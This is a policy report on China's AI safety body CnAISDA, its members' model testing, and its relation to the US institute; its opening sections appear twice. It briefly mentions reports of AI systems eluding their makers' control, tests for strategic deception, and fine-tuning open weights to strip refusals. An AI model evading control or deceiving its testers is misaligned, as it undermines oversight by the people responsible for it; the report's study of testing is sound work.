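# A Chinese AI Safety Institute and Its Exchanges with the US Institute

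## What is an AI safety institute, and why would one in China matter to the United States?

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and helps to write standards for them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Within a year Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union had similar bodies, some under other names. In February 2025 China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is a network of existing institutions rather than a testing agency. An American official who wants to discuss a dangerous model with China therefore has to work out whom to contact and whether that person can act on the problem.

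*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three are technical government institutions that work only on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. They can test a model and report what they find, but they cannot block its release, and they usually get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

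### Models and tests

The institutes concentrate on *frontier models*, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The Bletchley Declaration, which every government at Britain's AI Safety Summit signed in November 2023, defines the term to include highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with narrower systems whose capabilities could do comparable harm. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, and most of all about cybersecurity and biotechnology. China sent a delegation led by a vice minister of science and technology, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* The United States and China have therefore both signed on to this definition, which gives them modest common ground.

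An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The testers can't ask for the weapon itself, but they can write questions about parts of the work that are safe to test, such as why a laboratory procedure has failed. They can put the same questions to several models and to human experts and compare the answers. Another team can repeat the test to check the result.

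*Red teaming* is less structured than evaluation. Testers act as attackers and try whatever they can think of to make the model fail or misbehave, for instance by getting it to give instructions it normally refuses to provide. Red teaming tends to find weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for, but evaluations are better for comparing models, and neither method can prove that a model is safe.

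An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can watch for abuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. A developer loses these controls when it releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can keep them and train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

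### What the institutes do

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations running through all of it.

Research has mostly meant practical, empirical work on how to test models, with some more basic research on AI safety. On 1 May 2026, for example, the American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the evaluation in comparing other models with American ones, then discusses the significant security vulnerabilities described in the institute's published research.

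Standards work produces guidance that others can follow. It ranges from light, voluntary procedures in Japan and the United States to the European Union, where the AI Office sets standards that feed into binding regulation. A recent American example, which NIST announced in the autumn of 2026, is a set of key practices for incidents that happen while a developer is training or evaluating a model: how to be ready for one, and how to respond. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency to which the American institute belongs.)

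Cooperation means working with companies, scientists and other institutes. The British and American institutes have jointly tested a model before its release, which NIST lists among its past work. That is about as close as two governments have come to sharing the work of safety testing. Such a test is demanding because each side needs its own testers and the developer has to give a foreign government access to an unreleased model.

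Araujo and colleagues report complaints that AI safety institutes specialize too narrowly, neglecting either national competitiveness or fairness and bias. Some analysts think the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies. Others worry that their closeness to industry, though productive, may make them less impartial. I think this last worry is hard to dismiss for any body that depends on companies to grant it access voluntarily.

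## What is an AI safety institute, and why would one in China matter to the United States?

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, studies their risks and helps write standards for them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Within a year, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union had similar bodies, some under other names. China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, not a testing agency. An American official who wants to discuss a dangerous model with China therefore has to work out whom to contact and whether that person can act on the problem.

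*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three are technical government institutions that work on the safety of advanced AI rather than on AI policy as a whole, and none has regulatory powers. They can test a model and report what they find, but they cannot block its release, and they usually see an unreleased model only because the developer agreed to show it.

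### Models and tests

The institutes concentrate on *frontier models*, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The Bletchley Declaration, which every government at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 signed, defines the term to include highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with narrower systems that could do comparable harm. The signatories worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. According to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, China sent a delegation led by a vice minister of science and technology. The United States and China have therefore both signed on to this definition, which gives them a modest piece of common ground.

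An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The testers can't ask the model for the weapon itself, but they can test parts of the work that are safe to score. For example, they can write questions about why a laboratory procedure has failed, put them to several models and to human experts, and compare the answers. Another team can then repeat the test and check the result.

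*Red teaming* is less structured than evaluation. Testers play the attacker and try whatever they can think of to make the model fail or misbehave, for instance by coaxing out instructions it normally refuses to give. Neither method can prove that a model is safe, but red teaming tends to find weaknesses that nobody had thought to write a test for, and evaluations are better for comparing models.

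An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can watch for abuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model loses these controls once it releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can keep them and train the model further until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

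### What the institutes do

Araujo and colleagues sort the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations running through all of it.

The research has mostly been practical, empirical work on how to test models, with some more basic research on AI safety. On 1 May 2026, for example, the American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the evaluation in a passage on how models compare with American ones, then discusses the institute's published research on significant security vulnerabilities.

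Standards work produces guidance that others can follow. It ranges from light, voluntary procedures in Japan and the United States to the European Union, where the AI Office sets standards that feed into regulation. A recent American example, which NIST announced in the autumn of 2026, is a set of key practices for incidents that happen while a developer is training or evaluating a model: how to be ready for one, and how to respond. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency to which the American institute belongs.)

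The institutes cooperate with companies, scientists and one another. The British and American institutes have even jointly tested a model before its release, which NIST lists among its past work. Joint testing is demanding because each institute needs its own testers and the developer has to give a foreign government access to an unreleased model.

Araujo and colleagues report complaints that the institutes specialize too narrowly, neglecting either national competitiveness or fairness and bias. Some analysts think the institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies. Others worry that their closeness to industry, though productive, may make them less impartial. That worry is hard to dismiss for any body that relies on companies to grant access voluntarily.

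### One American institute, three names

The idea of an AI safety institute came from Britain, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with around £100 million and dozens of researchers. At the Bletchley summit on 1 November, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the United States would launch an institute to evaluate known and emerging risks of frontier models and promised a formal partnership with the British one, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. The Department of Commerce set it up within NIST as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). It started small, with $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues.

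US AISI's first name change came under President Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Lutnick justified the change by saying that national security had for too long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S.*).

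The US institute lost the word "safety" from its name when it became CAISI, but it kept much of its testing work. It stayed in NIST and was told to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It was also told to assess the AI systems of "adversaries", look for backdoors in them, follow the state of international competition, shield American companies from burdensome foreign rules and help ensure American dominance of international standards. In March 2026 a NIST (2026) presentation listed tracking strategic competition with China as one of CAISI's five focus areas. Any Chinese institute that works with CAISI will be working with an office whose duties include looking for hidden flaws in Chinese models.

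In the autumn of 2026 CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of an executive order of 29 September. The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on websites and in reports and letters. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order the same day, and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes the official reason, that the new term "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology. Trump said that the technology is not artificial and is very powerful. Hindustan Times adds another motive, an attempt to improve AI's poor public image.

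The order probably caused the center's new name, though this is an inference. NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, shows a modification date of 30 September, the day after the order, and the new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The center's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. Its six listed tasks are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Under the order, "super intelligence" covers exactly the technologies that the law already defines as artificial intelligence. So the second renaming, unlike the first, seems to have changed very little about the work. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026),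 the center also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

### A new agency or a network

Governments have built these institutes in different ways. Britain made a new organization, and the United States made a new unit inside an old agency. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator with authority over the whole European AI market, and it does an institute's work as a secondary role. Elmgren and Guest count it as an institute mainly because it represents the EU when the institutes meet. Canada and France have used networks that draw on existing bodies.

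China's CnAISDA is of this last type, a network, so its form is not unusual in itself. A network is quick to set up, and it spares a government the fight over which ministry or laboratory gets to run the institute, because every member keeps its existing role. The drawback is mostly for outsiders, who may find it hard to tell who speaks for the network, which members run tests, and whether anyone can make a promise that binds the rest.

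### The case for a Chinese counterpart

China builds some of the world's strongest models and releases many of them as open weights. The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June 2026, and CAISI then assessed it. American testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model thoroughly, but normally only once everyone else has it too, including people who mean to misuse it. If the testers find something alarming, nobody can recall the model. A Chinese body with access before release could find the same problem while the developer still had time to fix it. American testers have much less to examine when Chinese companies keep models closed or use them only internally.

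Harm from such models would spread beyond the country that made them. A criminal anywhere can run an open-weight model, and a computer worm or a pathogen will cross borders regardless of whose model helped design it. Harm from an AI accident in either country would also cross borders. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming reports of AI systems that eluded their makers' control. China and the United States therefore have equal reason to want early notice of an accident in the other country.

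An institute isn't strictly necessary for any of this, since governments could talk through diplomats and scientists through conferences. But Elmgren and Guest argued in November 2024, before CnAISDA existed, that a single official body would make it easier. Without one, foreigners must guess which Chinese organizations are influential, and may spread their effort across several whose influence is doubtful. A single body with a mandate could also coordinate the various Chinese interests before a meeting. It would presumably have an established way to raise questions with the Communist Party leadership, which would speed up decisions.

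Elmgren and Guest make a modest case that a Chinese institute would make contact easier and faster, which could matter if two governments had to find the right person during an emergency. Kenya and Australia were invited to the first meeting of the International Network, the group of national institutes that began in November 2024, though neither had an institute at the time. On a narrow subject, such as how to measure whether a model helps non-experts make bioweapons, existing Chinese research organizations could already give fairly authoritative answers. A Chinese institute also wouldn't guarantee that other countries would cooperate with it, and Elmgren and Guest describe Washington's general attitude to engagement with China as frosty.

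The question "does China have an AI safety institute?" covers both whether a body exists and whether it has authority. Its existence is a matter of record, since it would have founders and members. Its authority depends on whether it can get access to models before release and whether anyone with power acts on its findings. The American case shows that an institute can exist with little authority. CAISI continued to test frontier models and had some of the best technical people in Washington, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had any legal duty to listen to it.

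A powerful Chinese institute would not guarantee useful exchanges. Each side might hold back what the other most needed to know, or the shared work might mainly help a rival build stronger models. Exchanges with a weak institute could still do some good, because engineers can compare test methods without having the power to block anything.

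## Has China created an AI safety institute?

For the first fifteen months after Britain and the United States announced their institutes, China had none, although several prominent Chinese scientists wanted one. In June 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, held a panel on AI safety at its annual conference. Responding to comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, several Chinese panelists were enthusiastic about a Chinese institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats that panel as the first real sign that China might create one. A month later the Communist Party's leaders included an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" among their goals for the next five years. They didn't say which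 risks they had in mind, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

Several groups then seemed to compete to become China's AI safety institute. The city governments of Shanghai and Beijing each set up a body with "AI safety" in its name, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. CnAISDA's Chinese name has the same meaning, so the idea of a network was probably circulating at least five months before CnAISDA's launch.

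China had still announced nothing when the International Network of institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China was not a member. According to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, observers privately had several theories about why China was not included. Chinese ministries might have been slow to agree, or the organizers might have wanted only like-minded countries. Chinese officials might also have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina could not establish which theory was right, but it concluded that China was left out at least partly because it had no institute.

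### The search for a counterpart

In late 2024, a foreign institute that wanted a Chinese partner had to choose one itself. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published that October, was a guide to the possible partners.

To find out whether China had an AI safety institute, Elmgren and Guest went through English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including reports by Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing. They searched in Mandarin on Google and on Sogou, a Chinese search engine, using two possible translations of "AI safety institute" and pairing "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and international cooperation. They also ran these searches on Chinese government websites alone.

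To qualify, a body had to do at least one of an institute's core jobs (research, standards or cooperation) and either belong to the Chinese government or have close links to it. If the job was only a sideline, Elmgren and Guest wanted more than one piece of evidence, such as several publications. These rules excluded most university and company laboratories, as well as agencies that only fund research. The method favors bodies that publish, so it could miss a ministry that tests models in private.

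Vocabulary was another difficulty. The Mandarin word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", and a Chinese test of a model's *ānquán* may look for politically unwelcome answers, for help with weapons, or for both. Elmgren and Guest therefore describe what each body's "safety" work consists of. They recommended five bodies:

| Body | What it is | Recommended for | Part of CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
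| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Evaluations | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institution | Technical research, evaluations and international cooperation | Yes |
| TC260 | Committee of China's national standards body | Standards | No |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy research institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation | Through Tsinghua |
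| BAAI | Government-backed research institution that also builds models | International cooperation | Yes |

CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI each did some work of all three kinds, so Chinese organizations were already doing much of an AI safety institute's job before China had one. TC260's record was more mixed. In February 2024 it issued technical guidance that encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks", such as AI systems that deceive people or improve themselves, but the guidance set no tests for these risks. A later draft of a more authoritative national standard left them out.

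Elmgren and Guest also explained why they would avoid some candidates. Researchers at Peng Cheng Laboratory had worked on AI safety, but the laboratory has close links to the Chinese military. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a model off the market, but it is also the country's main online censor. They also had doubts about Zeng's Chinese AI Safety Network, partly because its website existed only in English. They warned against reading even their recommendations of the five bodies they favored as blanket approval.

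### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA became publicly known a few days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. DigiChina looked at its new website on 6 February 2025 and found many dead links and no Chinese version. The site listed ten experts without giving their roles and named no director.

The formal launch took place on 11 February, at an official side event of the summit. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance organized the event, and Xue Lan, the Tsinghua institute's dean, chaired it. He called the new body China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it would represent China in dialogue and collaboration with other such institutes, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). More than 150 people registered on site, and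 foreign speakers included Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

The network's eight founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Unlike the others, CCID has little to do with AI. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and helps run industry bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues guess that it may provide administrative support or speak for industrial development in a group otherwise made up of people who worry about safety.

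The people behind CnAISDA are better known than the organization. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he said humans had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that it would eliminate them if humans did nothing. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became CnAISDA's main public advocate, though its website did not mention her when Singer and colleagues wrote. The experts listed on the site include Zeng, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Wei Kai of CAICT.

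In Chinese, the body is called a research "network" (*wǎngluò*) and "development" comes before "safety", while the English name uses "association" and puts safety first. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, and that they may have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network. The founders don't seem to have settled on the wording at once. Fu called the body a "Network" in an English newspaper article that week, and the Tsinghua institute's report of the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline but "Safety and Development" further down.

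CnAISDA's relation to the state is also unclear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and the Tsinghua institute made the same claim. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has since publicly confirmed the support. CAICT and CCID are parts of a ministry, and the state supervises every other member. But nobody has published a decree that sets CnAISDA up, assigns it to a ministry or gives it powers.

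CnAISDA's stated job is to represent China in talks with AI safety institutes abroad. At the launch, the founders shared a document with six proposals for international action. They want the United Nations to be the central forum for AI governance, with the institutes discussing common risks and sharing good practice. They call for cooperation against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, for scientific agreement on red lines, and for early warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The remaining proposals cover shared standards and information, international research networks, and help for poorer countries. The document is closer to a diplomatic program than to a work plan, because it contains substantial requests for governments and scientists but no tests for CnAISDA itself to run.

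CnAISDA would have struggled to run any. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no evidence that it had its own staff, research team or budget, and the three authors reported the same that October. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua.

### How the founders won official backing

Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents to find out how CnAISDA came about. They credit a small group of "policy entrepreneurs," well-connected people who push an idea through a political system.

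The group's members already had standing in China before the institute existed. Xue chaired the official advisory committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to always keep AI under human control. Xi Jinping, China's leader, sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. Fu had led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019, and her center at Tsinghua had long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Professors in China often bring policy ideas to the leadership, and those at Tsinghua are especially well placed to do so.

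Contacts abroad then made the subject respectable. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, prominent Chinese and Western scientists signed an open letter in Oxford calling for coordinated action. Within weeks, the Chinese delegation at the Bletchley summit saw two governments announce institutes to address the same risk. From then on, the Chinese experts could argue that China needed someone to send to these discussions.

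The body they designed required little of the government. Because it was a network, officials did not have to choose among the rival bidders. It also imposed no safety rules on Chinese developers at a time when the leadership wanted AI to revive economic growth. Its name includes both "development" and "safety," which the party's formula weights equally. The network gave China a place in international discussions, which it had missed in San Francisco because it had no such body.

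Singer and colleagues infer from this that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global talks, while its founders sincerely fear a catastrophe. The inference fits the network's design well, since a government that mostly wanted safer models would probably have paid for some testers. They did not know which department had approved the network, and suggested only that it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission. The later statement by a Commission official is consistent with that guess but doesn't confirm it.

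### What CnAISDA has done since

CnAISDA's public activity has centered on the World AI Conference, which Shanghai hosts every July. In 2025 the conference drew more foreigners than before, and CnAISDA held several well-attended panels there with Chinese and foreign experts. The speakers discussed how countries might verify each other's AI work by technical means, and the possible risks of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Elmgren and colleagues think these ideas were new to many people in the audience.

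CnAISDA also endorsed a set of safety commitments by Chinese companies at the 2025 conference. An industry alliance that CAICT manages had published the original version in December 2024, with seventeen signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The alliance modeled it closely on the pledges that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul. The CnAISDA version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among its signatories. Signing such commitments may have little effect. Three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul pledges, and Elmgren and colleagues found in October 2025 that none had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

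On 18 July 2026, during that year's conference, CnAISDA organized a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including delegation members from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. They discussed how to evaluate models, whether countries could recognize each other's standards, and what role AI safety research institutions should play. The Institute for AI International Governance, one of the hosts, gives this account in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) and mentions no agreement.

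The technical work presented that evening was the members' own. Yao presented a Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory described a model for grading how mature an organization's safety work is. The hosts said that CnAISDA itself would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation" but named no evaluation it had carried out.

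CnAISDA's leading figures also work outside it, and that work is easy to mistake for CnAISDA's own. In April 2026, Yao and other scientists met at the Royal Society in London and signed a statement on AI-driven attacks, warning that groups with limited technical skill might gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), this was the fifth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao co-founded that series in 2023, before CnAISDA existed, and two other organizations hosted the London meeting. CnAISDA's members can also act alone, as BAAI did when it worked with Singapore on red teaming.

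In its first year and a half, CnAISDA held meetings, represented China at them, and added its name to a pledge that another body had written. These activities match the job its founders described in Paris, and none of them required a laboratory.

### Who tests models in China

CnAISDA has no testers of its own, but several of its members do. In an August 2025 note on its web page *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, IAPS pointed out that its earlier study had covered most of CnAISDA's members.

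CAICT has evaluated AI products since 2018. Its testing platform, Fangsheng, is named after the earliest standardized measure in Chinese history. The platform scores a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and offenses against "public order and morality". It also checks for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may mean that its designers worry about losing control of AI. Companies probably take part largely because a good score helps them sell. In 2026 CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for the year's first batch of safety assessments, as the newsletter ChinAI reported in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT therefore has a regular testing service, though a company that expects a bad score could presumably stay away.

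BAAI's platform, FlagEval, mainly measures how capable a model is, but its "safety and values" category shows how broad the term *ānquán* is. The category tests whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) or harms the national image, as well as whether it produces material for cyberattacks, helps with crimes or reveals private information. Only the results on cyberattacks, crime and privacy could be useful to an American tester. Cooperation with BAAI has also become riskier for Americans since March 2025, when the United States put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist.

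Shanghai AI Laboratory does the work closest to that of the American and British institutes. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and built SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons as well as psychological manipulation. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of advanced models. They also used the framework to analyze the risks of various Chinese and foreign models and published the results.

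According to Elmgren and colleagues, the Shanghai analysis was a significant step forward because Chinese testers had previously paid limited attention to dangers such as strategic deception by a model and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory ran tests with Inspect, software that the British institute developed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said the Shanghai team's choice of risks and its methods had moved closer to those of British and American testers. This would help testers in different countries compare results and find out why they differ. Elmgren and colleagues still consider Chinese work of this kind far less mature than American and British work.

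The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance serves the city of Beijing, began in September 2024, and appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. It is not a CnAISDA member, but its director, Zeng, is one of CnAISDA's listed experts and works at a member institution, the Institute of Automation.

Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that Chinese authorities had also begun to build a safety benchmark for AI models. It covers concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. These problems are common and less serious than a model helping someone build a weapon.

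China therefore has quite a few testers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a distributed and specialized set of safety and evaluation institutions emerging there. The quality of the testing is harder to judge. Singer and colleagues found the nature and quality of some members' evaluations unclear. Graylin spoke to Chinese developers and to people close to the regulators at the 2026 conference. He reported that regulators still mostly understand safety as control of information, and that frontier developers generally treat it as compliance with rules. He saw more interest in loss of control at some of the safety institutions. His informants are anonymous, but their accounts agree with the contents of FlagEval.

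Chinese developers themselves publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Only nine had results published by the day of release. The Indian Express, in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, notes that companies may have run tests in private and that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The count covers developers' disclosures, so it is weak evidence of how good the Chinese institutes are. But with so few results published, foreigners who want to know how safe a Chinese model is will often depend on tests by someone other than its developer.

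### A counterpart or a diplomatic front

The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events at the Paris summit, was skeptical of CnAISDA from the start, calling it hardly an organization at all because it has no secretariat or executive body. The newsletter took the loose structure as a sign that Chinese research institutions had no common leader on AI safety, and that the government either hadn't decided what it wanted or preferred to leave things as they were. It predicted that CnAISDA would mainly represent China in talks and probably wouldn't evaluate models in the short term.

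That prediction has held up well. By July 2026 CnAISDA had organized events and reissued a pledge, and its hosts did not claim in their own account of that month's dialogue that it had run any tests. Its lack of staff and money, at least through October 2025, is probably the best evidence for the skeptical view, because a government that wanted a working institute could easily have paid for one. Its network structure is weaker evidence, since Canada and France chose the same structure.

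The case for calling CnAISDA a real counterpart depends on its standing and its members. It is a single body that claims to represent China, and a senior planning agency has confirmed that the government supports it. Elmgren and colleagues call it an authoritative formal channel, although they say it has done little of substance about risks that could spread worldwide. Its members include several of the country's main testing institutions, which have working laboratories, and its leading figures can reach senior officials.

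Both readings can be true because a counterpart to the US institute must do similar work and have enough standing to deal with it, and in China different bodies meet these two requirements. CnAISDA has the standing to open a conversation on China's behalf. Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and a few other organizations do the work that resembles the US institute's, and no public document gives CnAISDA the right to direct it. "Chiefly diplomatic" is the more accurate of the two descriptions of CnAISDA itself.

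If American testers found that a new Chinese open-weight model gave unusually good help with cyberattacks, they could ask CnAISDA to arrange a meeting and could reasonably expect a reply. They would need Shanghai AI Laboratory, or another member with testers, to check the finding by downloading the model and repeating the test. If the Chinese team got the same result, it could publish the finding or tell the developer, but neither the team nor CnAISDA has any known power to make the developer act.

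## Will Beijing give an AI safety body the power to test frontier models?

Several Chinese agencies could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. But those agencies mostly can't tell whether a model is dangerous, and the institutes that could tell them have no right to see it before release. To fix this, Beijing would have to give the institutes some authority or add testers to one of the agencies. By November 2026 it had done neither, though it had drafted rules that officials would struggle to apply without a competent tester.

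### Who gives the orders

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest to being a gatekeeper, since companies must file with it before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. It also regulates online content, data security and algorithms. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 analysis of which officials matter for AI in each country, notes that the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The agency's reviews have long emphasized ideology. In 2024, officials regularly graded algorithms on how well they complied with socialist values, according to Mint's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?*. The CAC gets technical help from bodies such as CNCERT/CC, the national emergency team for computer security.

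The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, has power over investment. Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access* reports that in April 2026 the NDRC ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The agency's AI work is about data centers and industrial policy, and Asia Society does not consider it primarily a technical agency. The Ministry of Commerce controls technology exports, though the NDRC can bypass it and intervene in sensitive cases.

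The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets industrial policy and technical standards, and it has CAICT's voluntary testing service. The Ministry of Science and Technology decides which research to fund and has sent vice ministers to the international summits. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad, but it has too little rank, money and technical knowledge to direct the other ministries, and it relies on Tsinghua professors for advice.

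Outsiders know least about the security services. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security rules on companies and investigates cybercrime, while the Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. Asia Society credits both with strong cyber expertise. The military has its own teams that watch for useful commercial breakthroughs. Any of these bodies may be testing models in secret, and public documents would not reveal it. Asia Society has the impression that the civilian institutes, at least, have no arrangement with the police to test models under classified conditions.

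Authority is also divided at the top. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, has a seat on the party commission above the CAC. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees planning and science. A second vice premier, He Lifeng, runs the trade talks with the United States and has allies inside the NDRC. A third, Zhang Guoqing, oversees the industry ministry. Asia Society thinks Xi prefers to balance these men rather than put all of AI under one of them. If so, a strong testing agency would upset the balance by giving more power to whichever official it reported to.

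### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society names five functions that a government needs to govern frontier AI and negotiate about it: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy, and access to the leaders who can authorize a decision. Neither China nor the United States has one body that combines them. The people who know how to test models often lack power, and the people with power often cannot test models. Asia Society calls this the *expertise-authority gap*. In China it looks roughly like this:

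| Function | Who does it in China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluation | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, BAAI and a few others | Power to demand a model or delay its release |
| National-security review | Ministries of State Security and Public Security, the military | Any visible link to the institutes that test frontier models |
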